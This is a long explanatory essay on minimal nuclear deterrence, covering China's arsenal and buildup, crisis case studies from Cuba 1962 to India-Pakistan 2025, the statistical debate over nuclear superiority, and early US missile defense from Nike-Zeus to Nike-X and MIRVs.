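The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program before it produced a bomb. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was negotiating a test ban in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. In April 1964 Robert Johnson of the State Department's policy planning staff concluded that an unprovoked attack was not worthwhile. It would probably set the program back only a few years, and he did not expect a small Chinese arsenal to change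 the balance of power much, because China would risk its own destruction by using it. On 15 September President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let the test happen than attack without provocation.

China tested a bomb of about 22 kilotons on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. The uranium in its fallout surprised the Americans and showed how little they knew about their potential targets. Their analysts had been watching a suspected reactor at Baotou, but the uranium came from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which they did not think was ready. An attack aimed mainly at Baotou would have missed the plant that supplied the bomb's uranium.

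China built up its forces slowly. For more than 15 years its missiles and bombers could reach American bases in Asia and a growing number of Soviet cities, but not the continental United States. In 1980 it tested the DF-5, which had enough range, over the Pacific. It had only a handful of them in silos during the 1980s and about 20 from the 1990s into the 2000s. Crews stored the warheads separately and needed hours to prepare a missile for launch. At the end of the Cold War, the United States had more than 10,000 strategic warheads. By 2012, after China had added truck-mounted missiles, Forsyth still counted only about 30 Chinese missiles that could reach the continental United States.

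In 2010 the political scientists Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros asked why China had accepted such a vulnerable force for so long. Poverty and weak technology were part of the reason, and so was Mao's politics, which made it dangerous for officers to debate strategy. But Fravel and Medeiros found that Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping also sincerely believed a few weapons were enough. Neither thought a country could win a nuclear war or that China was likely to fight one. They mainly wanted to keep the United States and the Soviet Union from threatening China with nuclear weapons, as the United States had done in the 1950s. They thought the number of weapons mattered little for that purpose as long as China could hit back.

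Avery Goldstein compared China, Britain and France in a book published in 2000. Like Waltz, he argued that even a doubtful ability to retaliate could deter an attacker, who could not be sure of destroying every weapon. Other analysts call the attacker's doubt first-strike uncertainty. Goldstein thought it gave middle-ranking powers robust and affordable security, because they did not have to match the superpowers or trust an ally.

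To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 20 missiles, an attacker needs a 99.7 percent chance of destroying each one. If each attacking warhead works 80 percent of the time, as NRDC assumed, and always destroys its silo when it works, the attacker needs four warheads per silo, or 80 altogether. The United States could easily spare 80, but it could not rule out a twenty-first missile or a Chinese launch before the warheads arrived.

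Boyd reports that Lieber and Press calculated in 2006 that American weapons had a chance "well above 95 percent" of destroying all 20 of China's silo missiles. Even a 95 percent chance would leave a one in twenty risk that a warhead of several megatons would hit an American city. An American president might accept that risk if he were sure that China was about to launch, but it is hard to think of anything else that would justify it. The model also leaves out the attacker's uncertainty about the target. Lieber and Press's broader claim that small forces are becoming easier to find is more worrying for China.

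China's experience is better evidence for minimal deterrence than Britain's or France's, but it is still only one case. American leaders had no strong reason to attack China after the 1960s, and for much of the period they cooperated with it against the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union did have a reason in 1969, when it fought China on their border and Soviet officials hinted at a strike on China's nuclear sites.

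### The forces in 2026

The figures below are estimates for January 2026 from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda publish the most widely used estimates of nuclear arsenals. The stockpile is the number of warheads available for use, and deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

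| Country | Stockpile | Deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 280 |
| Britain | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 |

Russia and the United States have about 83 percent of the total. These are estimates, and they have become less certain since February 2026, when the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals expired, ending their obligation to exchange data.

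Britain's force is the smallest of the three for its task. Its 120 deployed warheads are enough to arm three submarines with 40 each, and 40 warheads of 100 kilotons amount to about 8.6 equivalent megatons. In 2021 the government raised the limit on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads and stopped publishing how many it deploys.

Britain's main problem is probably the reliability of its submarine force rather than the number of its warheads. According to Kristensen and Korda, maintenance delays have stretched patrols to between 150 and 200 days, up from 60 to 70 days in the 1970s. Britain has not had a successful Trident test launch in more than a decade, though the United States regularly tests the same missile successfully. Because Britain's force depends on one submarine, it has little room for breakdowns or exhausted crews.

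### Whether the buildups count against minimal deterrence

China's nuclear stockpile has more than doubled since 2019, when SIPRI estimated it at 290 warheads. The American Defense Department expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. China has also built three fields with about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and the German broadcaster DW reports that it is building 30 more in mountainous regions in the east. It now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. If a few dozen missiles were enough to deter an attack, this expansion seems to waste a great deal of money.

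One explanation is that China still wants only the ability to retaliate, which has become harder to maintain. The United States has better sensors and more accurate weapons than it did in the 1990s, and has begun to build missile defenses. Aiming two warheads at each of the 320 silos would take 640, more than a third of what the United States has deployed. Even empty silos give China some of this protection, as Waltz expected dummy weapons to do. The Defense Department believes that more than 100 of the silos contain missiles, but nobody has published evidence that those missiles carry nuclear warheads.

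Other details fit this explanation. Kristensen and Korda do not think China has put multiple warheads on the missiles in the new fields, although it knows how. It would probably do so if it wanted to destroy American silos as cheaply as possible. China is also building satellites and radars that would let it launch before an attack arrives. In November 2025 it repeated its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and it says it keeps its forces at the minimum that national security requires.

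The other explanation is that China wants its arsenal to do more than prevent a nuclear attack. A larger force might make the United States more reluctant to defend Taiwan, or allow China to answer a limited American nuclear strike with a limited one of its own. Mao and Deng had little interest in such uses. A government with either aim might build the same silos and say the same things about minimum levels, so the construction does not show which aim China has. Arming the silo missiles with several accurate warheads each would be much stronger evidence of a wider aim.

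On either explanation, China's leaders no longer trust a force like the one they had in 2000. This is evidence against the idea that 20 vulnerable missiles will always be enough. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a small force is enough if it can survive an attack, because even with 1,000 warheads China would have a smaller force than the United States or Russia.

France's plans are smaller, but they depart further from its original doctrine. In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss using French nuclear weapons to protect other European countries. Two weeks later he announced that two squadrons of nuclear-capable Rafale fighters would move to the Luxeuil air base in eastern France by 2035. Kristensen and Korda expect the move to roughly double the number of such aircraft, now about 50, and to increase the stockpile. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that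 they could coordinate their nuclear forces and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both.

A few more squadrons would still leave France's arsenal far smaller than America's or Russia's, and they are weak evidence of how many weapons France needs to protect itself. Protecting Poland is harder. In Gallois's formula, Poland might be worth about as much to an attacker as France, but the attacker would think p, the chance that France would retaliate, was much lower, because France would still be intact and would have everything to lose. More aircraft that France could visibly send to an ally might raise p somewhat, but they would not remove the doubt that de Gaulle expressed to Kennedy, and a Polish leader could now ask a French president whether he would trade Paris for Warsaw.

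## Crises between unequal nuclear arsenals

If a small nuclear force makes a country the equal of a much larger power, the larger power should do no better than the smaller one in a crisis. But the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued in a 2018 book that the side with more nuclear weapons has tended to prevail in crises, citing cases such as Cuba in 1962, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969 and the fighting at Kargil in 1999. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (2026), Preble and Ruiz reexamined the records of those crises and concluded that superior powers could frighten their rivals but not compel them.

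Kroenig's argument is about risk. In a crisis neither leader wants a nuclear war, but each step either one takes makes an accident or a loss of control more likely, and the leader who can tolerate more of that danger gets his way. Strategists call this brinkmanship. The calculation resembles Gallois's. If r is the chance of war, C its cost and V the cost of giving way, a country should stand firm as long as

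r × C < V.

Suppose the stronger power would lose 10 cities in a war and the weaker one 50, and each values the dispute at one city. The stronger power can accept a risk of war of up to 10 percent, but the weaker one only 2 percent. If the dispute is over the weaker power's own territory, which it values at 10 cities, it can accept 20 percent and outlast its rival. The argument that the stronger power has the advantage also holds only if a leader who would lose 10 cities feels much freer to take risks than one who would lose 50. Charles Glaser, a critic quoted by Preble and Ruiz, thinks such differences mean little once tens of warheads have hit major cities.

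### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. An American spy plane photographed them on 14 October, and on 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that Nikita Khrushchev remove them. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October.

In 1962 the United States had about 25,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,350. The gap was even wider in weapons that could reach the other country's homeland, since the United States could deliver thousands of warheads and the Soviet Union had only a few dozen intercontinental missiles. According to figures Preble and Ruiz cite, 158 Soviet warheads had reached Cuba when the blockade began, and 95 to 100 of them were ready for use. About 80 were for cruise missiles that could only have hit an invasion force. Only six to eight of the missiles that could reach American cities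 were operational.

This enormous advantage does not seem to have reassured Kennedy. On 16 October, the first day of his meetings about the missiles, he asked what difference they made, since "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway." After the crisis he told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been "a substantial deterrent to me." He believed there were about two dozen, and an air strike might have missed two or three of them.

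Kennedy also made concessions in return for the Soviet withdrawal, publicly promising not to invade Cuba and secretly agreeing to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had warned that such a trade would destroy the allies' faith in American protection. Kennedy thought any rational man would consider it "a very fair trade," and he sent his brother Robert to offer it privately to the Soviet ambassador. The president never told Vice President Johnson. Bundy later wrote that "we misled our colleagues, our countrymen, our successors, and our allies" into believing that standing firm had been enough.

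The best evidence for Kroenig's side is that Khrushchev gave up his missiles publicly, while the United States agreed in secret to remove obsolete missiles from Turkey. The treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, attended many of the meetings and later said that American nuclear preponderance "made the Russians back off." But Dillon did not know about the agreement on the Turkish missiles. Six other former officials, including McNamara and Bundy, wrote in *Time* in 1982 that nuclear superiority had not driven their decisions. Kroenig discounts their essay because they were criticizing President Reagan's arms buildup. That is a fair objection to an essay written twenty years later, but it does not apply to what Kennedy said in October 1962.

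The United States also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, so it could have blockaded or invaded the island without any advantage in warheads. Nobody can separate the effects of the two kinds of superiority in a single case. The nuclear imbalance did help cause the crisis, because one of Khrushchev's aims was to put more warheads within reach of the United States.

During the Cuban missile crisis, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could rely on the size of his arsenal to prevent a mistake at sea. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. Its captain thought war had begun and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, refused to consent. This account of events aboard rests largely on one officer's memory, and it is uncertain how close the crew came to firing.

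### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island in the Ussuri River and killed 31 people. The fighting spread along the border, and in August Soviet forces killed 28 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, two thousand miles away. China had perhaps 50 nuclear warheads, few of which could reach important Soviet cities, and the Soviet Union had about 10,000.

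The Soviets broadcast nuclear threats into China by radio and asked other governments how they would react to an attack on its nuclear plants. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department analyst over lunch how the United States would react. Davydov said China would not retaliate, because it would fear a larger Soviet attack. On 27 August the CIA's director, Richard Helms, publicly revealed the Soviet inquiries. Two weeks later Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, met his Soviet counterpart at the Beijing airport, and border talks began in October.

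Kroenig calls this "a rare case of successful nuclear compellence." Preble and Ruiz answer that the Soviets got no territory or concessions and that the talks lasted more than two decades. China tested two nuclear weapons that September, one of about three megatons. Preble and Ruiz go too far in saying that the Soviets got China to do only what it was already inclined to do, since they acknowledge that China had been refusing to talk. The Soviet threats brought China into talks, and there was no second ambush like the one in March. These were modest gains for a country with about 200 times as many warheads as China.

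Soviet superiority alone did not make the threats believable. Michael Gerson found that Chinese leaders began to take them seriously when they learned that Moscow was sounding out foreign governments. They became so alarmed that they suspected the Soviet negotiators' plane might be carrying nuclear weapons. Mao and other leaders left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so. The Soviets had wanted to frighten China into backing down, but their threats also made an accidental launch more likely.

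China's small arsenal may not have been the main restraint on the Soviet Union in the 1969 border crisis. Nikolai Ogarkov, who later led the Soviet General Staff, argued that a few Soviet nuclear weapons would hardly annihilate a country of China's size, and that China would fight on relentlessly. That prospect would have worried him even if China had no nuclear weapons. The crisis is therefore weak evidence that a few warheads deter a superpower, but fairly good evidence that having thousands does not enable a superpower to make a large country give up what it cares about.

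### India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025

In the spring of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied mountain positions above the Indian town of Kargil. India fought to retake them, but its government forbade its forces to cross the line. In July, with India winning and the United States pressing Pakistan hard, Pakistan's prime minister agreed to withdraw.

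Kroenig attributes Pakistan's withdrawal in 1999 partly to India's nuclear advantage, relying on later statements by the Indian defense minister, George Fernandes, and the national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra. Preble and Ruiz point out that he accepts this testimony but rejects McNamara's and Bundy's, even though historians can check the Americans' memories against thousands of pages of records and cannot yet do the same for the Indians'. Neither country reliably knew which had the better arsenal in 1999. Pakistan was already losing the battle and had almost no foreign support, so its withdrawal can be explained without nuclear weapons.

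Pakistan started the fighting a year after both countries had shown that they had the bomb. A possible reason is what scholars call the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1965. Nuclear deterrence can make smaller wars more likely. If a nuclear war would destroy both sides, neither will start one. But each side also knows that the other does not want a small war to grow into a nuclear one, so it may expect to get away with a limited attack.

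The stability-instability paradox fits Kargil, although Pakistan had also sent fighters into Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, long before it had nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons still restrain countries in small wars, because leaders cannot be completely sure that the fighting will stay small. In Kargil, India accepted heavier losses rather than cross the Line of Control. General V. P. Malik, who led the Indian army, later wrote that India had room to fight below the nuclear threshold but had to use it carefully.

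India went further in 2025. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at what it called terrorist camps, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, though the two countries dispute how many, and both sides then attacked with drones and missiles. On 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire that day.

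South Asian Voices, a website on the region's security, has applied Kroenig's argument about nuclear superiority to India and Pakistan, but superiority can explain little about their 2025 conflict because the two arsenals were about the same size. The stability-instability paradox, in which nuclear weapons deter major war but leave room for smaller conflicts, explains more. The arsenals did not prevent the two countries' heaviest exchange of strikes in decades, but neither army invaded and the fighting lasted four days.

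Pakistan has tried to make limited attacks more dangerous for India by building short-range nuclear weapons and refusing to promise not to use them first. *Threading the Needle* (2025) calls such a policy an "asymmetric escalation" posture. It argues that a nuclear state can sometimes coerce another by threatening a limited conventional victory, but must win with enough restraint to avoid a nuclear reply. It predicts that such coercion will rarely succeed and that nuclear superiority will contribute little when it does. India showed in 2025 that it could strike deep inside Pakistan, but it is much less clear whether this has changed Pakistan's behavior.

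### Counting who wins

Political scientists have also tried to settle the question with statistics. The January 2013 issue of *International Organization* included two studies that seemed to contradict each other.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, examined 52 cases from 20 crises in which one nuclear state faced another. He found that the state with more warheads was more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional strength and for the kinds of states that get into nuclear crises.

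In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann examined 210 military threats between 1918 and 2001 demanding a change in the status quo. They found that nuclear states' threats were no more likely to succeed than other states' threats. They argue that a threat works when the challenger can seize what it wants or punish the target without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are of little use for capturing territory, and using them would badly damage the challenger's own interests. Preble and Ruiz report that, in Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, nuclear states' threats against non-nuclear opponents succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for threats by non-nuclear states.

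The two studies measure different things. Suppose a weaker nuclear state demands a province from a stronger one, which refuses and keeps it. Kroenig's method would count this as a win for the stronger state. Sechser and Fuhrmann would count it as a failed demand by the weaker one, because they study only compellence. *Militarized Compellent Threats*, the paper that introduced their data, explains that the older collections of crises do not separate deterrent threats from compellent ones, and Kroenig used one of those collections. He also compared nuclear states with each other, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear states with non-nuclear ones. Both findings would be correct if a larger arsenal helped its owner keep what it has but not take anything.

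Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalyzed Kroenig's data and found that his result did not hold when they made other reasonable choices about case classification and statistical model. They found more support for the value of a force that can survive an attack. Kroenig's result rests on only 20 crises, so reclassifying a few of them can change it.

In a debate on the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig called Sechser and Fuhrmann's results bizarre. In 10 of their 29 statistical models, states with nuclear weapons did significantly worse at coercion than states without them, and in several others conventional strength seemed to be a handicap. He concluded that the data must favor weak states. A commenter suggested that weak states may make threats only when they expect to win, but Kroenig replied that Sechser and Fuhrmann's own tests ruled this out.

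According to another post on Duck of Minerva, a success rate may not measure power, because strong states may demand more. Suppose one state demands a tenth of a disputed region and succeeds half the time, while another demands four-tenths and succeeds a quarter of the time. The second state fails more often but gains twice as much on average. Sechser and Fuhrmann's percentages therefore cannot prove that nuclear weapons give no leverage, though they make it hard to believe that the leverage is large.

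Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, found that attempts at nuclear compellence succeeded about 30 percent of the time, and they think both sides of the debate neglect how crises begin. If leaders can see a confrontation coming, those who expect to lose will avoid it. The crises that still occur will be between evenly matched opponents, so their arsenals will not predict the winner. A large nuclear advantage should matter more when the threat surprises the target.

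Judgments about who won a crisis, or even who was making demands, can also be arbitrary. The political scientist Kyle Beardsley gives the example of Cuba in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*. Kennedy was demanding that Khrushchev remove missiles, which is compellence, but he wanted to restore the situation of a few months earlier. Bell and Macdonald (2019) argue in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* that nuclear crises do not all work the same way, so it is not surprising that studies get different answers when they choose or classify cases differently. With so few cases, the documents from Cuba and 1969 are probably better evidence than either set of statistics.

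Jervis blamed habit for American leaders' pursuit of nuclear superiority, but there are other explanations. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, found that neither the American nor the Soviet government ever settled on the view that mutual vulnerability would last, even after the technical basis for it was in place by the mid-1960s, and both kept trying to escape it. Alexandre Debs, a political scientist cited by Preble and Ruiz, suggests that a leader who stopped seeking superiority would also have looked incompetent, because there had been too few crises to prove that superiority was useless.

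### North Korea

North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States or South Korea. In 2017 it conducted its largest nuclear test and tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. President Trump threatened it with "fire and fury," and his officials discussed a limited strike. He did not order one, and in 2018 he met Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, in Singapore.

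Both artillery and nuclear weapons have protected North Korea. In 1994, before it had a usable nuclear weapon, President Clinton considered attacking its reactor at Yongbyon and decided against it partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. Nuclear missiles later extended the danger to Japan and then to the United States. Iran had powerful missiles but no bomb in June 2025, when American aircraft attacked its uranium enrichment plants. The United States has made no such attack on North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006.

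North Korea has had much less success using its arsenal to get concessions. In February 2019 Kim met Trump again in Hanoi and asked him to lift most of the sanctions in return for closing Yongbyon. Trump refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement. American troops are still in South Korea, and the sanctions remain, though Russia and China have largely stopped enforcing them.

North Korea has also used limited force, as the stability-instability paradox would predict. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. An international investigation concluded that a North Korean torpedo was responsible, which North Korea denies. That November North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong, and South Korea returned fire but went no further. However, North Korea had carried out raids and bombings for decades before it had nuclear weapons, so acquiring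 them may have added little to its willingness to take such risks.

### Russian threats over Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, having given up the Soviet ones on its territory in the 1990s.

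Russia's nuclear threats probably helped keep NATO troops out of the war in Ukraine. President Biden refused to send American forces or enforce a no-fly zone, saying that a direct clash with Russia would be the Third World War. He also delayed sending some weapons, including long-range missiles. Russia and the United States have arsenals of similar size, so superiority cannot explain his caution. The United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine, however, and Biden might have stayed out even if Putin had made no threats.

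*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, describes a related worry that a nuclear state might seize territory and then rely on its arsenal to discourage anyone from taking it back, as Russia may have done in Ukraine in 2014. The state would then be using deterrence for conquest without making an explicit nuclear demand.

Putin tried something like this in September 2022. He annexed four Ukrainian regions that his army only partly controlled, promised to defend them by all available means, and said he was not bluffing. The day after the annexation, Ukrainian troops entered Lyman, a town in one of the annexed regions, and in November they retook the city of Kherson. American officials feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon that fall, but it did not. Western governments kept sending arms and eventually sent most of the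 types of weapons they had first withheld.

In August 2024 Ukraine invaded the Russian region of Kursk and held part of it for months. In June 2025 it used smuggled drones to damage bombers in Russia's nuclear force. Russia had said it might use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on that force, but it responded with conventional weapons.

### What the equality covers

Ukraine's invasion of Kursk shows that a nuclear arsenal does not always protect all of its owner's territory. The invasion threatened a strip of farmland and a few small towns, which Russia could expect to recover with its army. Destroying Ukrainian cities with nuclear weapons would have risked a wider war and alienated China and India. If Ukraine had been able to march on Moscow, nobody could have counted on Russia to show the same restraint.

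Argentina made a similar calculation in April 1982, when it seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic with about 1,800 inhabitants. Its leaders did not believe that Britain would destroy Buenos Aires over the islands, and they were right. Britain sent a fleet and retook them with conventional weapons, losing 255 lives.

A small arsenal offsets a large one most when a country's survival or its main cities are at stake. It does little to protect a distant island or a border district, but a large arsenal does not protect them much better, as the Soviet Union found in its 1969 border conflict with China.

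## Missile defense from Nike-Zeus to the treaty of 1972

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy worried that an air strike might miss two or three Soviet missiles, because the United States had no way to stop them once they were in flight. The Army was already testing the Nike-Zeus interceptor to shoot down such missiles. On 19 July 1962, three months before the crisis, one of the interceptors came close enough to an American test missile over the Pacific to have destroyed it with a nuclear warhead. Over the next 13 years the United States spent heavily on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, but it finished only one site and closed it within five months.

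### How Nike-Zeus worked

In 1955 the Army asked Bell Laboratories to study missile defense. In the Second World War, an air defense that shot down 10 to 15 percent of the attacking planes was considered acceptable. The designers thought a defense against nuclear missiles had to destroy 95 to 100 percent of them, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Nike Zeus* (2009). They expected only 10 to 15 minutes of warning, so they planned to automate most of the work and let the human operator only veto a launch.

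Nike-Zeus used four kinds of radar. The first searched the sky and found the incoming warhead far out in space, along with any decoys the missile had released. The second tried to distinguish the warhead from the decoys, and the third tracked it precisely. A computer then calculated where an interceptor could meet the warhead and launched one. The fourth radar guided the interceptor to that point, where its own nuclear warhead exploded.

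In 1962 the Army moved the system to Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands and began firing at Atlas missiles launched from California. Hubbs recounts in *Where we began* that the first test, in June, failed because of a radar malfunction. In July the interceptor rolled too fast and lost hydraulic power in the last ten seconds, but still passed within two kilometers of its target, a distance the U.S. Army's *A Majestic Bullseye* describes as lethal. The test on 12 December was a complete success. By November 1963 the Army had run 13 tests, of which nine succeeded, three partly succeeded and one failed.

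Nike-Zeus had a remarkable test record for a new weapon, but a real attack would have been much harder to stop. According to Time's *The Flyswatters*, the Atlas in the July test carried a transmitter that helped the interceptor find it. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought the system would be relatively ineffective in a real war.

Nike-Zeus's radars turned mechanically and could follow only a few objects at a time, so a large attack would overwhelm them. Decoys could also fool the system easily. In space there is no air to slow anything down, so a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead. In the atmosphere the balloon slows and the warhead pulls ahead, but the Nike-Zeus missile was so slow that the crew had to launch it while the target was still in space.

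The third problem was radar blackout. A nuclear explosion high in the air strips electrons from the surrounding gas, and for a while radar waves cannot pass through it. An attacker could explode one warhead early to hide the others, and the defender's own interceptors could also cause a blackout.

The Kennedy administration turned from Nike-Zeus to a more advanced design in January 1963. McNamara later said that if the United States had spent $13 to $14 billion to build the system the Army proposed in 1959, it would have had to replace most of it almost before it was working.

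### What a 90 percent defense lets through

Even good interceptors are unlikely to stop every warhead in a large attack. If a defense has a 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead, an average of 10 out of 100 will get through, and the chance of stopping all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 0.003 percent. To have an even chance of stopping all 100, the defense would need about a 99.3 percent chance of stopping each one.

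The Army planned to fire three Nike-Zeus missiles at each warhead to improve the odds of intercepting it. If each works 90 percent of the time, and one failure does not make another more likely, all three miss only once in 1,000 attempts.

| Interceptors | Attack | Warheads that get through, on average | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 warheads | 10 | 0.003% |
| 200 | 100 warheads | 1 | 37% |
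| 300 | 100 warheads | 0.1 | 90% |
| 300 | 100 warheads and 900 decoys | 73 | practically zero |

In the last row, the radars cannot distinguish decoys from warheads, so the defender can fire at only 300 of the 1,000 objects. On average, 30 of those are warheads, and the interceptors stop 27. To restore a 90 percent chance of stopping every warhead, the defender would need 3,000 interceptors.

The table overstates the defender's chances because it assumes that interceptors fail independently. If they all depend on one radar, and the enemy has a one in ten chance of destroying it or blacking it out, no number of interceptors can raise the chance of complete success above 90 percent.

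### Nike-X

The new design, Nike-X, addressed the first two weaknesses of Nike-Zeus, as *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* explained late in 1966. Engineers replaced the turning radars with fixed phased arrays, which steer their beams electronically, about a million times faster than a machine could. One radar could therefore track many objects at once. Engineers also developed Sprint, a short-range interceptor that could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, so its crew could wait until the air had separated the light decoys from the warheads.

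A Sprint battery could protect an area only about 25 miles in radius. One plan called for 1,100 Sprints around the 25 largest cities, an average of 44 per city. The attacker could choose one city and send more warheads than its Sprints could handle, while the Sprints elsewhere went unused. It could also explode warheads on the ground outside the defended areas and let the wind carry the fallout in.

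To cover the rest of the country, the Army planned a long-range interceptor called Spartan, which could reach targets more than 400 nautical miles away. About a dozen batteries could give some protection to the whole United States. But Spartan worked above the atmosphere, where decoys are hardest to recognize and blackout is worst. McNamara did not know how many warheads the Soviets would have to explode to blind the American radars. Both countries had done few tests at the relevant heights, and the test ban of 1963 prevented more. Higher-frequency radars worked better through the disturbed air, but they were more expensive.

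### What it cost to beat a defense

In the 1962 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara estimated the cost of overcoming a missile defense, based on American preparations to overcome a Soviet one. Decoys and similar devices would cost less than a fifth as much as the defense, and enough extra missiles to overwhelm it would cost between a tenth and a half as much.

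His 1966 estimate was less one-sided. He assumed that the Soviet Union would respond to an American defense with mobile missiles, and he showed that the ratio depended on how many Americans the Soviets thought they needed to be able to kill.

| American deaths needed for deterrence (millions) | American spending offset by one Soviet dollar |
|---|---|
| 22 | $4.00 |
| 33 | $2.00 |
| 44 | $1.00 |
| 55 | $0.80 |
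| 66 | $0.60 |

The attacker's advantage in this table depends on the second of the five conditions, that a few arriving weapons are enough. McNamara's standard was killing a fifth to a quarter of the population, roughly 44 to 55 million people in the United States of the 1970s, and at that level the two sides would have spent about the same. If destroying ten cities were enough, as Bundy thought, the attacker's advantage would have been much larger than two to one.

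McNamara also thought the American estimates were 50 to 100 percent too low. Higher estimates would improve the ratio for the Soviets, although their missiles might also have cost more than he expected.

McNamara then estimated what would happen if the Soviet Union struck first in 1976. Without a defense, about 100 million Americans would die. A $20 billion system with Sprints around 50 cities would reduce that to 10 million if the Soviets did not respond, but 75 million would die if they added 650 mobile missiles. McNamara concluded that the defense would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense." Yet by his own estimate, which assumed that the defense would work well, it would still save 25 million lives. His numbers better support the narrower claim that the defense would not free the United States from Soviet deterrence. He estimated that if the United States struck first, Soviet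 retaliation would still kill 70 million people.

### The Moscow system and multiple warheads

The Soviet Union had begun to build its own defense around Moscow. It used a large nuclear-armed interceptor that the Americans called Galosh, with radars that turned mechanically, like those of Nike-Zeus. In 1966 American intelligence expected at least 96 launchers, but the Soviets stopped at 64. Analysts thought the system would do well against a small attack but could not handle a heavy one.

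Earlier estimates of the Moscow defense were probably too generous. According to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017), it was later learned that the system could handle only six or seven incoming missiles. The American official Spurgeon Keeny thought a "very small number of missiles" with decoys and chaff, clouds of material that reflect radar, could probably overwhelm it. Strategic Air Command still planned massive nuclear strikes on the sites, so in a war the defense might have drawn more warheads to the Moscow region. Britain, with one submarine on patrol, considered the same defense serious enough to justify Chevaline.

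A second system, which the Americans called Tallinn, stretched across the northwestern approaches to the Soviet Union. Some analysts thought it was meant to stop bombers, and others thought it could also stop missiles. Before it proved to be an antiaircraft system, McNamara decided to plan as if the Soviets would have missile defenses around their major cities by the early 1970s.

The main American answer was the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. A good enough radar may be able to tell decoys from warheads, but the defender must shoot at every real warhead. The warheads also travel far enough apart that one interceptor cannot destroy them all. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a force plan for 1968 to 1972, proposed MIRVs for 400 Minuteman missiles and for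 the Poseidon missiles of 31 submarines.

A Poseidon submarine had 16 missiles, which typically carried ten warheads each. If it fired all 160 warheads at Moscow, and each of the city's 64 interceptors had a 90 percent chance of hitting one, about 102 would get through, even without decoys.

The first MIRVs entered service in 1970, although the Soviet Union had not built the nationwide defense that had helped to justify them. The Air Force also valued MIRVs because they could hit more targets, including missile silos. That ability later made land-based missiles on both sides more vulnerable.

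### McNamara's compromise

In June 1967 President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch McNamara explained to a "bemused" Kosygin why missile defenses were destabilizing, according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021). Kosygin had told reporters in London that February that a system for preventing attack did not cause an arms race, and the American theory did not persuade him to leave Moscow undefended.

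Johnson was losing popularity over the Vietnam War and feared that Republicans would accuse him during the 1968 election of allowing an "ABM gap." China also tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967. According to Spinardi's *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (2010), Johnson pushed McNamara to accept some kind of deployment.

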